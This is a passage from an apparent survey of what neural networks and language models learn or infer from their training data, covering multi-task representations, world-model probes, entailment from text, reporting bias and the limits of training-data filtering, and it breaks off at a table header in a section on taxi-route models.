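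Park takes this as partial support for the idea that fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one. The single-task networks had also reached high accuracy, so poor performance doesn't explain why they differed. Every network trained on 42 million lines in total, but the data held a million distinct lines per task. Networks with more tasks therefore also saw more varied examples, which is a possible confound.

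Theory can explain why the coordinates were decodable. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) studies a network that receives noisy observations of a hidden point and must say on which side of several lines the point lies. An ideal network gives each answer as a probability, which depends on how far its best estimate of the point is from the line. For example, if each observation has a standard error of 0.2, the average of four has a standard error of 0.1. An answer of 84% then means the estimate is 0.1 beyond the line, because 84% of a normal distribution lies below the point one standard deviation above its mean. Distances from two lines that aren't parallel fix a point in the plane, so any network that gives both probabilities correctly must contain the estimated coordinates.

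The theorem requires at least as many tasks as the hidden point has dimensions, and boundaries that face in enough different directions. It also requires noise, because without it every answer would be 0% or 100% and would reveal only which side of the boundary the point is on. Two related papers give a similar count. *Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations* (2023) requires as many independent tasks as latent dimensions to guarantee recovery up to a linear transformation. *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning* (2022) proves recovery up to order and scale from the same number of tasks, under further assumptions.

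It is probably a coincidence that similarity levelled off at two tasks and the cities have two coordinates. Vafidis and colleagues count every line as a separate task, while a single one of Park's tasks includes many different questions about each city. By their count, even Park's single-task networks had plenty of tasks. The theorem therefore helps explain why one of Park's tasks was enough to make the coordinates decodable, but not why adding a second made networks more alike.

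### Adding cities to a finished map

Park then invented 100 cities, collectively called Atlantis, and placed them in the Atlantic Ocean. To test whether the seven-task network could learn about these cities from one task and then use them in the other six, Park trained it further on 100,000 lines from one task, each involving an Atlantis city. Park also mixed in some of the original data to prevent forgetting.

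Further training on angles let the network use Atlantis substantially better in all the other tasks, while further training on distances let it use Atlantis only for distances. Park next tried all 21 pairs of tasks, expecting each pair to do as well as the better of its two tasks alone. Several pairs did worse, and all of them included distance. When Park fitted a probe on ordinary cities and applied it to Atlantis, the probe's errors were nearly ten times as large for networks whose further training had included distance as for the others.

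The distance data contained enough information to place Atlantis, because distances to three known cities that don't lie on one line determine where a new city is. A network that trained on Atlantis from the start placed it as accurately as any other city, so its location was not unusually hard to learn. The failure must therefore come from how further training changed the network. Park suspects that training on distances stores new cities in parts of the activations that the other tasks don't use, but the experiments do not establish this. Tasks also tended to transfer better when their single-task networks had resembled each other more, although the correlation was weak. A network with about four times as many parameters had the same problem with distance.

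### Objects that look the same

Almost all of Park's tasks led to decodable coordinates. In other experiments, the choice of target determined whether a property could be decoded at all. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, built PokeWorld, a simulated arena in which a robot finger pushes an object. The object's mass m, drag γ and stiffness k change from one episode to the next, but it always looks the same. Away from the walls, its velocity v follows

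m dv/dt = f − γmv, with f = kd^(3/2)

where f is the force from the finger and d is how far the finger presses into the object. Drag determines how quickly the object slows once the finger lets go, whatever its mass. Mass determines how much speed a push adds. Stiffness changes the height and length of the peak in contact force, but hardly affects the object's motion.

The networks were joint-embedding predictive architectures, which predict their own future representations. All of them received images and the commands sent to the finger. Tan and colleagues varied whether a network also received sensor readings of the finger's motion and touch, and whether it had to predict them. The table gives the R² of linear probes on periods that included contact.

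| Sensor readings received | Sensor readings predicted | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Motion and touch | None | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| None | Motion | 0.17 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| None | Touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| None | Motion and touch | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Motion and touch | Motion and touch | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

The network in the second row received every touch reading, yet a probe could not decode the stiffness from it. The network in the fourth row received no touch readings but was trained to predict them, and a probe could then decode the stiffness. It must have inferred the stiffness from the images and commands, probably from how the finger rebounds. Tan and colleagues also trained a separate estimator directly on the correct stiffness, and it failed when the images showed only the object's path and not the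 finger.

The training objective explains the pattern. Under squared error, the best prediction is the average of the target given what the network knows, so a property helps only if knowing it changes that average. Stiffness barely changes future images but strongly affects future touch. To check this explanation, Tan and colleagues reduced the weight of contact moments in the touch target from 4 to 1, 0.25 and 0. The R² for stiffness fell from 0.49 to 0.31, 0.10 and 0. They ran each weight only once, but the steady decline is hard to explain any other way.

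How far ahead a network predicts matters for the same reason. A slightly higher speed hardly changes the next image, but after sixteen steps it puts the object in a noticeably different place. In networks that received only images, the R² for velocity was 0.30 when they predicted one step ahead, and 0.64 when they predicted one, four and sixteen steps ahead. Networks that made three separate one-step predictions, with the same total weight in training, reached only 0.39. This may partly explain why Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found velocity harder to recover than position.

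The results also hold for recordings from real robots, with one difference. A probe could read the current contact force from an untrained network that received force readings, with an R² of 0.91, because the random weights passed the information along. The score was 0.88 after training with force as a target, but fell to −0.16 after training without it. Unlike in PokeWorld, networks that had to predict force from images alone also failed, scoring −0.21. Their images were small and grey and may not have shown the force at all, in which case making it a target could not help.

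### Readable but ignored, used but hard to read

Drag is harder to estimate during contact, because the finger's push affects the motion much more than drag does. Tan and colleagues' directly trained estimator recovered drag with an R² of 0.41 during contact using all the sensor readings, and 0.99 during free glides using images alone. Probes on the network that received and predicted everything also did much better during glides than during contact, though still far worse than the estimator.

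To measure whether forecasts depend on a property, Tan and colleagues used a slope ratio:

S = (change in the forecast per unit of the property) / (change in the real outcome per unit of the property)

Both changes come from regressions that hold the starting state and the other properties constant. If an extra unit of drag shortens real glides by 10 centimetres and forecast glides by 5, S is 0.5. S is 1 when the forecast changes as much as the real outcome, 0 when it doesn't change with the property, and negative when it changes in the wrong direction.

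For the network that received and predicted everything, S was 1.04 for drag, even though a linear probe read drag poorly. This can happen if a network stores a quantity that combines drag with something else. For example, a gliding object with speed v and drag γ travels a further v/γ before it stops, so an object with speed 1 and drag 2 has the same distance left as one with speed 2 and drag 4. A network could store that distance and forecast well, but recovering γ from it requires division, which a linear probe cannot do. Tan and colleagues have not shown that their network works this way.

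A property can also be easy to read from a network yet have little effect on its forecast. Tan and colleagues trained another network with extra targets designed to make mass, drag and stiffness easy to read. Just before a push, the R² for mass rose from 0.10 to 0.48. But S for mass rose only from 0.05 to 0.23 in the network's forecast of how far the push would move the object, compared with no push, and the forecast error did not fall. During glides, a probe could recover drag almost perfectly from this network, yet the network predicted longer glides as drag increased.

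The network could meet the extra targets with one part and make its forecasts with another. To test this, Tan and colleagues froze the network and trained new forecasting parts on top. A part trained to predict the network's future representation had an error of 0.34, on a scale where 1 means predicting no effect from the push. Supplying the true mass, drag and stiffness lowered this only to 0.33. A part trained to predict the difference between the two actions' results had an error of 0.19 without those values. Much of the information was therefore available, but the usual training target did little to make the forecasting part use it.

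To test whether the model uses the object's properties, the slope ratio relies on varying them in the simulated world, whereas the interventions described earlier change the activations directly. Because the simulator assigns the properties at random, a slope shows that a property affects the forecast, but not which activations carry the effect.

### Does a network keep only what its next prediction needs?

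The PokeWorld results suggest a tempting rule for language models: a network encodes a property exactly when it needs that property to predict the next token. The transformer trained on random bits already broke this rule, because it kept the first bit before it had any use for it. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, identify three ways in which training can produce a feature at a given position in a text:

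- Direct learning: the feature helps predict the next token.
- Pre-caching: the feature helps predict a later token, because attention lets later positions look up what earlier ones stored.
- Circuit sharing: the feature helps at some other position, and since a transformer applies the same weights everywhere, it also appears where it has no use.

Rofin and colleagues tested this on a transformer trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Only some squares affect which moves are legal next, though the others may matter later. Probes read the relevant squares more accurately than the irrelevant ones, and the gap widened in deeper layers, but accuracy on the irrelevant squares was still better than chance. They also traced how each route contributed during training. For the irrelevant squares, they could not distinguish the direct route's contribution from zero, but the other two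 routes' contributions were positive.

An independent researcher tested the rule more strictly by publishing predictions in a public code repository before training the networks. The study covered seven kinds of sequence, including Othello games, Bach chorales and flight records, with transformers of 0.27 to 13 million parameters. Two of the seven had predictions published in advance. The first was paths through mazes, where the next step depends on the current cell and the goal. The researcher predicted that the network would not encode the starting cell late in the path, meaning that a probe would score at most 0.10 higher on the trained network than on an untrained one. The prediction failed, as the probe scored 0.20 on the trained network and 0.05 on the untrained one, a gap of about 0.15.

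The researcher then weakened the rule to allow attention to carry distinctive pieces of the input forward even when the network didn't need them. The second test used logs of requests to a NASA website. As the weaker rule predicted, the size of a visitor's first request was decodable, with a gap of 0.17. The rule also predicted that a running count of large responses would be absent, since no single piece of the input contains it. But the count was decodable too, with a gap of 0.29, or 0.22 after the researcher allowed for the count rising with position in the session.

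These failures make the rule a less reliable practical guide, but they may partly reflect how hard it is to judge what a prediction needs. Some visitors download more large files than others. If each visitor has a hidden tendency to do so, an ideal predictor would use the number of large responses so far, so the researcher may have been wrong to call that count unnecessary. The starting cell is a better counterexample, but the network needs that cell for the first step, so circuit sharing could explain it.

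The study is also small. For the mazes and web logs, the researcher checked the networks' overall prediction scores but not whether the networks produced valid next steps. The researcher added the correction for position after the first result. The surviving idea, that attention carries input forward, had only about a 40% chance of passing the next serious test, by the researcher's own estimate.

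### Predicting the next internal state

Next-token training doesn't require a transformer to gather everything relevant about the past in one place, because attention can look up earlier tokens when they become useful. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) adds a second training target, in which a small additional network must predict the transformer's next final-layer activations from its current ones and the next token.

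They prove that if both kinds of prediction are perfect, the final-layer activations form a belief state in the broad sense, meaning that they contain everything from the past that matters for predicting the future. The current activations give the probabilities for the next token. Once that token is known, they also give the next activations, which give the probabilities for the token after that, and so on to the end. In the random-bits process, the final layer would have to hold the first bit as soon as it appeared, because the next activations depend on it. But the data stay the same, so a model trained this way still could not distinguish modes A and B of the three-mode machine without a lamp.

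Teoh and colleagues tested next-latent training on random taxi routes through Manhattan. Transformers trained this way and ordinary transformers both scored perfectly on choosing a legal next turn. When two routes had reached the same junction with the same destination ahead, the ordinary transformer continued them identically 65% of the time, and the next-latent transformer 71%. Next-latent training also reduced the effective number of dimensions in the activations from 160 to 53 and raised the share of valid routes after random detours from 85% to 95%. But a transformer trained to predict several tokens ahead did as well on detours and had 58 effective dimensions, so much of the benefit may come from predicting further ahead.

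Gains on ordinary text were small. For language models with 1.3 billion parameters, average accuracy on a set of standard tests rose from 58.8% to 59.2%, but next-token prediction got slightly worse.

Better performance after adding a prediction target does not prove that the network learned what the target contains. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) describes an experiment with agents in two simulated environments. In one condition, the training replaced the true result of each action with a real observation from another moment. The agents became much worse at predicting what would happen but kept a substantial part of their improvement on the tasks. Much stronger evidence comes from probing for a particular property while varying only its weight in the target, as Tan and colleagues did with touch.

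### Filling in the blanks

Other models learn by masked prediction, filling in a hidden part of a sequence from the rest. Cai and Shi (2026) show in *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction* that this training can give a network almost no signal about how common different kinds of data are.

Suppose half of all documents are code and half are prose, but a model has learned that only a quarter are code. When the whole document is hidden, the model gives code a 25% chance instead of 50%. But suppose part of the document is visible, and that part is 1,000 times more likely to occur in code than in prose. The correct probability of code is then 99.9%, and the model's is 99.7%. Its guesses about the hidden part will be almost as good as possible, so training hardly corrects the mistake.

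Cai and Shi prove that when larger visible parts of a document determine its kind, the penalty for getting the proportions of each kind wrong shrinks exponentially with the amount left visible. The proportions may still be identifiable in principle, because unlimited data and perfect training could detect even a tiny penalty, but a real model can score very close to the best possible and still have them badly wrong. Next-token training avoids this particular problem because the model must also predict the beginning of each document, where it has little or no context.

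Occasionally hiding nearly all the symbols also restores the signal. Cai and Shi simulated sequences of 63 symbols from two equally common sources, starting with one source's frequency estimated at 40% instead of 50%. When 31 symbols were always visible, their theory predicted that halving the error would take about 1.1 billion training steps, and it did not happen in any run within 100,000 steps. When a tenth of the masks left only one symbol visible, halving the error took 776 steps.

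## What people write down, how often, and what can be inferred from the rest

In most of the experiments described so far, a fixed rule turned the world into data, but text comes from people, who choose what to write to suit a purpose. They leave out what readers already know, and they usually avoid contradicting themselves. Because these habits are part of the data-generating process, some facts are missing from the text, but a model can also use the habits to infer facts that nobody states.

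Someone who has just written "I have two cats" is unlikely to continue with "I don't have a cat", which contradicts it, or with "I have a cat", which adds nothing. "One is orange" is a more natural continuation. We can therefore infer something about what sentences mean from which ones tend to follow one another.

### How a writer's choices can reveal meaning

A sentence x entails a sentence y if y is true in every possible world where x is true. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) ask whether a language model could learn entailment from text alone. In their theory, each writer has a belief about the world, but the model has no access to it and learns only how likely each text is on average across all writers.

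Their simplest writer picks at random among the sentences that are true in w and the option of stopping. Suppose writers are equally likely to believe that John has no cats, one cat or two, and the only possible sentences are a ("John has at least one cat") and b ("John has at least two cats"). A writer who believes John has two cats has three options (a, b or stopping), and a writer who believes he has one cat has two (a or stopping).

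Merrill and colleagues prove that, for such writers, x entails y exactly when "x, y" is as likely as "x, x". The probability of b followed by a is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27, and b followed by b is equally likely, so b entails a. The probability of a followed by b is also 1/27, but a followed by a has probability 1/3 × (1/2)² + 1/3 × (1/3)² = 13/108, more than three times as high, so a does not entail b.

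Real writers don't choose true sentences at random. A more realistic model follows the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers try to be informative without saying more than they need to. The probability that a writer with belief w produces the text z is

p(z | w) ∝ exp(αI(z; w) − c(z))

Here I(z; w) is the information that z gives a reader about w, c(z) is the cost of writing z, such as its length, and α sets how much the writer cares about being informative. The reader takes in every sentence completely, so a sentence that follows from earlier ones adds no information. If $ marks the end of a text, the theorem states that x entails y exactly when

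p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

The left side compares writing y after x with stopping after x. If x entails y, neither option tells the reader anything new, so the ratio depends only on the effort of writing y. The right side makes the same comparison after y itself, where repeating y adds nothing. The two ratios must therefore be equal when x entails y.

The reverse direction has an exception. When x does not entail y, writers who believe y have an extra reason to add it, and writers who disbelieve y never add it. These two effects can cancel, so the equation may also hold for rare pairs of sentences that nearly contradict each other, as Merrill and colleagues noted in a later erratum.

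They also prove a more general result that doesn't assume any particular kind of writer. Text determines entailment as long as languages with different entailment relations always differ in the probability of at least one text. This is the definition of identifiability, applied to meaning. The proof gives no method for finding the entailment relation.

Even when a method exists, it can require an enormous amount of data. Merrill and colleagues estimate that applying their equation to four-word sentences by counting would take about 10 billion sentences, roughly the size of the training data for GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Each additional word multiplies the requirement by about 21, so ten-word sentences would need around 10¹⁷. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but the equation includes p(yy), the probability of the same sentence appearing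 twice in a row. People rarely write that, so training does little to make the model's estimate of p(yy) accurate.

### The test gave the opposite result

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the equation on real language models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2. They took logarithms and turned it into a score:

log p(xy) − log p(x$) − log p(yy) + log p(y$)

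According to the theory, the score should be close to 0 when x entails y and usually higher when it doesn't. The researchers calculated the score for sentence pairs from four standard collections, in which crowd workers had judged whether one sentence entailed the other.

The score distinguished the two groups better than chance, but entailed sentences tended to score higher, the opposite of the theory's prediction. This reversal was generally stronger in models that predicted text better, and it remained when the researchers removed contradictory pairs. In more specialised tests, pairs involving "all" and "some" were also reversed, while pairs involving "and" and "or" followed the original theory.

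To find out why, they searched six collections of text, including books, news and restaurant reviews, for sentences that followed from the five sentences before them. After checking by hand, they found that between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences did. By their rough calculation, writers who avoided redundancy would produce such sentences less than about 0.005% of the time. Writers were repeating something in 44% of cases and summarising or drawing a conclusion in 36%. One reviewer, for example, listed several faults in a restaurant's oysters and ended by calling them disappointing.

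Writers might repeat themselves in case the reader missed something. Merrill and colleagues derived a version of the score that should correct for this, but it still gave reversed results. They think explanations are a more likely cause of the reversal. A good explanation makes its conclusion easier to take in, which reduces the effort of stating it. If Δ(x, y) is the amount by which writing x first reduces the effort of stating y, the score gains an extra Δ(x, y) − Δ(y, y). This extra term can be large when x entails y, because x then often explains y.

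The account doesn't yet predict which kinds of sentence will reverse, and some of the pattern could come from errors in the models' probabilities. Still, the experiment shows that inferring entailment from text depends heavily on what is assumed about the writer. The text did contain evidence of entailment, but anyone who used the 2022 theory to interpret it would have got most of the answers backwards.

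### What people don't bother to mention

Reporting bias is the gap between how often things happen and how often people mention them. Everyone breathes and very few people commit murder, but the phrase "people murder" is more common in text than "people breathe".

Suppose 90% of the bananas people write about are yellow and 10% are green. Writers mention the colour of 2% of the yellow ones, because readers expect it, and 40% of the green ones. Writers then call the banana yellow in 0.9 × 0.02 = 1.8% of all references to bananas, and green in 0.1 × 0.4 = 4%. A learner that estimated the share of green bananas from these counts alone would get 4 / (1.8 + 4) = 69%. The counts would be the same if 69% of the bananas were green and writers mentioned colour 5.8% of the time for both kinds. A learner therefore can't work out the true share from the counts without information about what writers choose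 to mention.

Other sentences may provide information that one sentence leaves out. An encyclopedia describes ripe bananas as yellow, and "the bananas are still green" suggests that they won't stay green. A learner can also take the source into account. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites experiments in which language models absorbed more from reliable sources than from sources that other training data contradicted.

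Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied reporting bias in image captions, which vision-language models use to learn how words relate to pictures. They predicted from Grice's principles that people writing captions would rarely mention where objects are relative to each other, how many there are, what is absent, or what happened before or after. Someone who photographs two pets will probably write "a cat and a dog", because "a cat left of a dog" would suggest that the positions mattered.

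The researchers searched the captions for words such as "left of", then checked samples by hand to estimate how many used those words to describe the image. They also tested models with multiple-choice questions about images, although some models answered the counting questions with a number instead. The table compares OpenCLIP, which learns to match images with captions from the web collection LAION, with Molmo, which generates text and was trained on more detailed descriptions.

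| | Position | Number | Absence | Before or after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of LAION captions | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| OpenCLIP accuracy (ViT-H/14 version) | 26% | 60% | 13% | 59% |
| Share of Molmo's training text | 2.2% | 16.8% | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| Molmo accuracy (7B-D version) | 88% | 84% | 41% | 81% |
| Chance | 25% | 11% | 25% | 50% |

By comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION captions. OpenCLIP did worse than chance on absence because it tends to ignore the word "not". It did best on number, the most common of the four, although the images in that test originally came from LAION.

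How often captions mention something only partly explains how well a model learns it. Molmo did much better than OpenCLIP on "before" and "after", even though the two sets of training text mention them about equally rarely. Molmo builds on a language model that had already learned from ordinary text, which may have helped.

To test whether scale removes the problem, Kamath and colleagues compared 32 OpenCLIP models, with training sets of 80 million to 2 billion image–caption pairs. More computation did not improve accuracy on position or time. It improved accuracy on number, but if the trend continued, reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computation. The error rate on absence stayed at about 87%. Adding captions translated from other languages lowered accuracy on everything except absence, where it rose from 11.5% to 15.5%.

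The information may still be in LAION, since 0.1% of 2 billion captions is about 2 million. But OpenCLIP learns by picking the right caption for an image from a batch, and recognising the objects is usually enough to do that. As with the proportions of code and prose in masked prediction, the data may contain enough information to answer a question that training barely rewards the model for answering. The scaling trends also come from one family of models. Several companies' models from 2024, with undisclosed training data, scored over 90% on position, but the best score on absence was 65%.

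Asking people for the missing information worked much better than collecting more captions. Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 images under four sets of instructions. Three sets came from existing datasets, and the researchers wrote the fourth to request all four kinds of information. The table shows how many of the 100 captions contained each kind.

| Instructions | Position | Number | Absence | Before or after |
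| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COCO (general description) | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (asks for number and position) | 17 | 38 | 3 | 0 |
| PixMo (asks for number and position) | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
| New instructions (ask for all four) | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

People could easily provide the information, but they mostly did so only when asked for that particular kind. Requiring longer captions mainly produced more of what people already tended to mention.

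The evidence that such captions improve models is more limited. The researchers further trained LLaVA-1.5, another vision-language model, on about 26,000 examples, of which 39% involved counting. Its counting accuracy rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after training on the same amount of ordinary data. The extra counting examples came from an existing dataset, not from the new captions, and the researchers didn't repeat the experiment for the other three kinds of information.

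### What words look, smell and feel like

Similar gaps may affect what language models learn about everyday concepts. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared how people and models rated about 4,442 words. The human ratings came from two earlier surveys with 829 and 3,500 participants. Seven scales covered qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine a word's meaning is. Six covered experience through the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five covered actions with different parts of the body.

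The researchers gave the same instructions to GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which had trained only on text, and to GPT-4 and Gemini, which had also trained on images. Because people disagree about such ratings, the researchers compared how well each model agreed with individual people to how well people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model agreed less than people did.

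| Model | General qualities (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Actions (of 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The decline from general qualities to senses and actions fits reporting bias. Writers often say whether they enjoyed something, but they seldom mention that they used their hands to pick up a cup. Xu and colleagues also suggest another explanation, that knowledge of actions depends more on having a body. Their comparison can't separate the two explanations, or show whether the information was missing from the text or was there but the models failed to learn it. A probe of the models' activations might detect information that their ratings don't reveal.

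GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales that people's ratings link closely to vision. The strength of that link explained 70% of the variation in improvement across the 18 scales. It explained 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement on PaLM. Images may have supplied what the text left out, much as recording the lamp's colour helped to distinguish the machine's hidden modes. However, the companies probably changed much else between these models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of images.

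### How frequency affects the form of a fact

A fact that people do write down may appear ten times or ten million times. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied how this affects the way a model stores it. They used relations that link a subject to an object, such as a musician to an instrument. When a model reads "Miles Davis plays the", it has activations s for the subject in a middle layer, and activations o in the final layer from which it predicts "trumpet". Many layers of nonlinear processing lie between the two. For some relations, though, a single linear formula approximates the whole computation for nearly every subject:

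o ≈ Ws + b

The researchers estimated W and b for each relation from eight examples, by measuring how small changes in s altered o. To test the result, they used the formula to calculate a change to s that should make the model give a different answer, such as "guitar" for Miles Davis. Their causality score is the share of these edits that succeed. A high score is evidence that the model uses the representation.

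They then counted how often each subject and object appeared together in the training data. For the OLMo models, they could reconstruct the exact training sequences, and they tested eight stages of training, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. The correlation between a relation's average co-occurrence count and its causality score was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation was 0.66 when they counted only the subjects and 0.59 when they counted only the objects.

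Relations reliably scored above 0.9 once their subjects and objects had appeared together in the training data an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B (7 billion parameters), 2,000 times for GPT-J (6 billion) and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B (1 billion). Larger models may need fewer examples, but three models are too few to establish this.

The stage of training mattered little once a relation had passed the threshold, which makes it less likely that the correlation simply reflects longer training. Suppose the two terms in each pair of a relation appear together 50,000 times, spread evenly over 2 trillion tokens. By the first stage tested, at 41 billion tokens, the model has seen each pair about 1,025 times, so OLMo-7B would probably already have a linear representation of the relation. But the researchers did not change the counts experimentally, and common relations, such as a country and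 its largest city, may differ from rare ones in other ways.

The thresholds also don't mark the point at which a model learns a fact. The stars and constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average. With five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B still named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but the causality score for this relation was 44%. A failed linear test is therefore weak evidence that the training data lacked the fact.

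Merullo and colleagues also used the quality of the linear formulas to estimate how often a term appeared in the training data. For objects, the estimate was within a factor of ten of the true count about 70% of the time, some 30 percentage points better than estimates based on the model's accuracy and confidence. The method still worked reasonably well when they fitted it on OLMo and applied it to GPT-J. But some errors were very large. For the constellation Boötes, the method estimated 974,550 appearances, when the true number was 2,817.

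### Removing a fact from the training data

If a model learns a fact from text, removing that text should prevent it from learning the fact. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with a hazardous area of biology. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove documents about that area. The stricter filter removed 8 to 9% of all documents.

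The filtered models did no better than chance on one form of a test about the removed material, and their performance on unrelated tests didn't noticeably suffer. This gap in their knowledge largely persisted through further training on about 300 million tokens of related text, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail much sooner. But the filtered models could still answer questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so filtering had kept the knowledge out without removing their ability to understand it.

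Filtering training data seems to work less well against tendencies, such as writing abusive text, than against precise scientific knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because such knowledge comes from a small set of documents, while a model can show a tendency without any precise knowledge.

Filtering can also fail if the remaining text implies the missing fact. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between known cities and five places identified only by labels such as "City 50337". The places were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, but no training example named them. Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the place in question, and the researchers added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them exactly to figures it had memorised.

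When asked which city a label stood for, the model named the right one 56% of the time on average. It could also answer questions about the country and its food, without writing out its reasoning. In principle the distances were enough to place each city, as they were for Atlantis. The new data contained only distances and directions, and the model's earlier training supplied the positions of the known cities and the names.

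GPT-3.5 probably inferred the locations during training, rather than working them out from remembered examples when asked. It essentially failed at the task when given up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt and no room to reason in writing.

Other tasks required the model to combine many weak pieces of evidence. In one, it was trained on individual flips of a coin that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. Telling these apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. In 22 of 24 cases, the researchers could tell which coin a model had been trained on by looking at the probabilities it gave to each answer, although the models often failed to state the right number.

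GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave both models. But the models were unreliable on more complicated problems. The researchers had also designed the training data around the hidden facts, whereas the clues in ordinary training data would be scattered among a vast number of irrelevant documents. Both models are now several generations old, so their failures are weak evidence about what current models can infer.

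Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, tested skills instead of facts. They withheld the training signal for particular skills from models of chess, Othello, web text and other kinds of sequence. One chess model got no training signal for replies to check, yet it was nearly as good at ranking the legal replies as a model that had received that signal. When models were later given the withheld data, they needed only a small fraction of the amount an untrained model would need, and that fraction shrank as the models improved.

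The models learned an equally difficult control rule much more slowly than the withheld skills. This suggests they regained those skills quickly because they had already learned related things, not because the skills were easy. A model with 7 billion parameters regained a withheld programming language in the same way. Marosi and Antal conclude that filtering delays learning a skill but does not permanently prevent it.

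*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports more favourable results. Removing individual tokens worked better than removing whole documents, and filtering became more effective as models grew, at least within the range tested. But the paper also warns that this trend could reverse if much larger models can learn from the few examples that a filter misses. The two papers measure different things, and a filtered model can fall further behind an unfiltered one but still catch up quickly once it sees the missing data. The effect of filtering also depends on whether the missing material can be inferred from what remains. Much of how to respond to check in chess follows from the way the pieces move, which a model can learn from the rest of the games, whereas the result of a particular laboratory experiment may not follow from anything else in the data.

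In *Under the Influence* (2026), researchers filtered out the text that supported individual facts, such as those linking two named entities. The filtered models lost only 52 facts in one collection of text and 261 in another, compared with models trained on the full data. But the full models knew few of the facts to begin with, and the better one scored only 13.4% on the complete test, so these small losses don't show that the filtered models inferred all the rest. Some correct answers may also have been lucky guesses, since the test was multiple-choice. To measure how much knowledge a model loses when text is missing, researchers need to start with facts that the unfiltered model reliably knows.

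*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) proposes the more drastic step of replacing the names of people, places and events with placeholders throughout the training data. This is meant to prevent a model from connecting any fact to a name, so that it has to rely on the documents it receives when someone uses it.

To predict whether removing a fact from the training data will keep a model from learning it, a developer can ask what else in the data would change if the fact were different. Suppose the developer wants to hide the location of town C. Deleting every sentence that states it would still leave travel times, weather reports and the names of neighbouring towns, all of which would be different if C were somewhere else. The name of C's dentist is easier to hide. Hardly anything else in the data depends on it, so deleting every mention would probably be enough, although a user could still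 supply the name by pasting the town's business directory into the prompt.

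## Data produced by someone choosing actions

Many datasets record people's choices, such as a taxi driver's turns, a chess player's moves or a doctor's treatments. The rule a person follows in choosing actions is called a policy, and it affects what a model can learn from the data in two ways. It determines coverage, because the data contain only the situations that the policy leads to. It can also cause confounding, if the person choosing knew something that affected the outcome but isn't in the data.

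Suppose a street from A to B takes five minutes to drive, while going through C takes four. Drivers who always take the fastest route never use the street, so their logs would look the same if the city had closed it. Logs from a few drivers who chose routes at random would show whether it is open. Suppose also that drivers cross a bridge only when the radio reports that it is clear. Every crossing in their logs is fast, so a model trained on them would predict a fast crossing even for a driver without a radio. More logs from drivers with radios would reinforce this error.

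### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, generated three sets of taxi rides from one map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each record lists an origin, a destination and the turns between them as compass directions. The first set contains shortest paths. The second contains shortest paths calculated after they randomly altered street lengths to imitate traffic. The third contains random walks. They trained transformers on each set to predict the next turn.

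All three models did well by the usual measures. The turn they gave the highest probability was legal nearly 100% of the time, and a linear probe on the last layer identified the current intersection in more than 90% of cases. The shortest-path model also found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips.

Legal next moves are weak evidence that a model has learned a game, however. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which the columns are 1,000 discs high and play continues until the board is full. A model that picked columns at random would choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a column is rarely full. A test would have to look many moves ahead to show that the model hasn't learned the game.

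They therefore compared whole continuations. A taxi's state is its current intersection and its destination, and the model accepts a continuation if it gives every turn a probability above 1%.

- The compression test takes two routes that lead to the same state. The same continuations are legal after both, so the model should accept the same ones. The score is the share of cases in which it does.
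- The distinction test takes two routes that lead to different states. If both intersections have a street going north, but only the first allows a turn east after that, then "north, east" distinguishes them. Recall is the share of such distinguishing continuations that the model accepts after the first route and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the model's own distinctions that are real.

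| Training data | Probe for current intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
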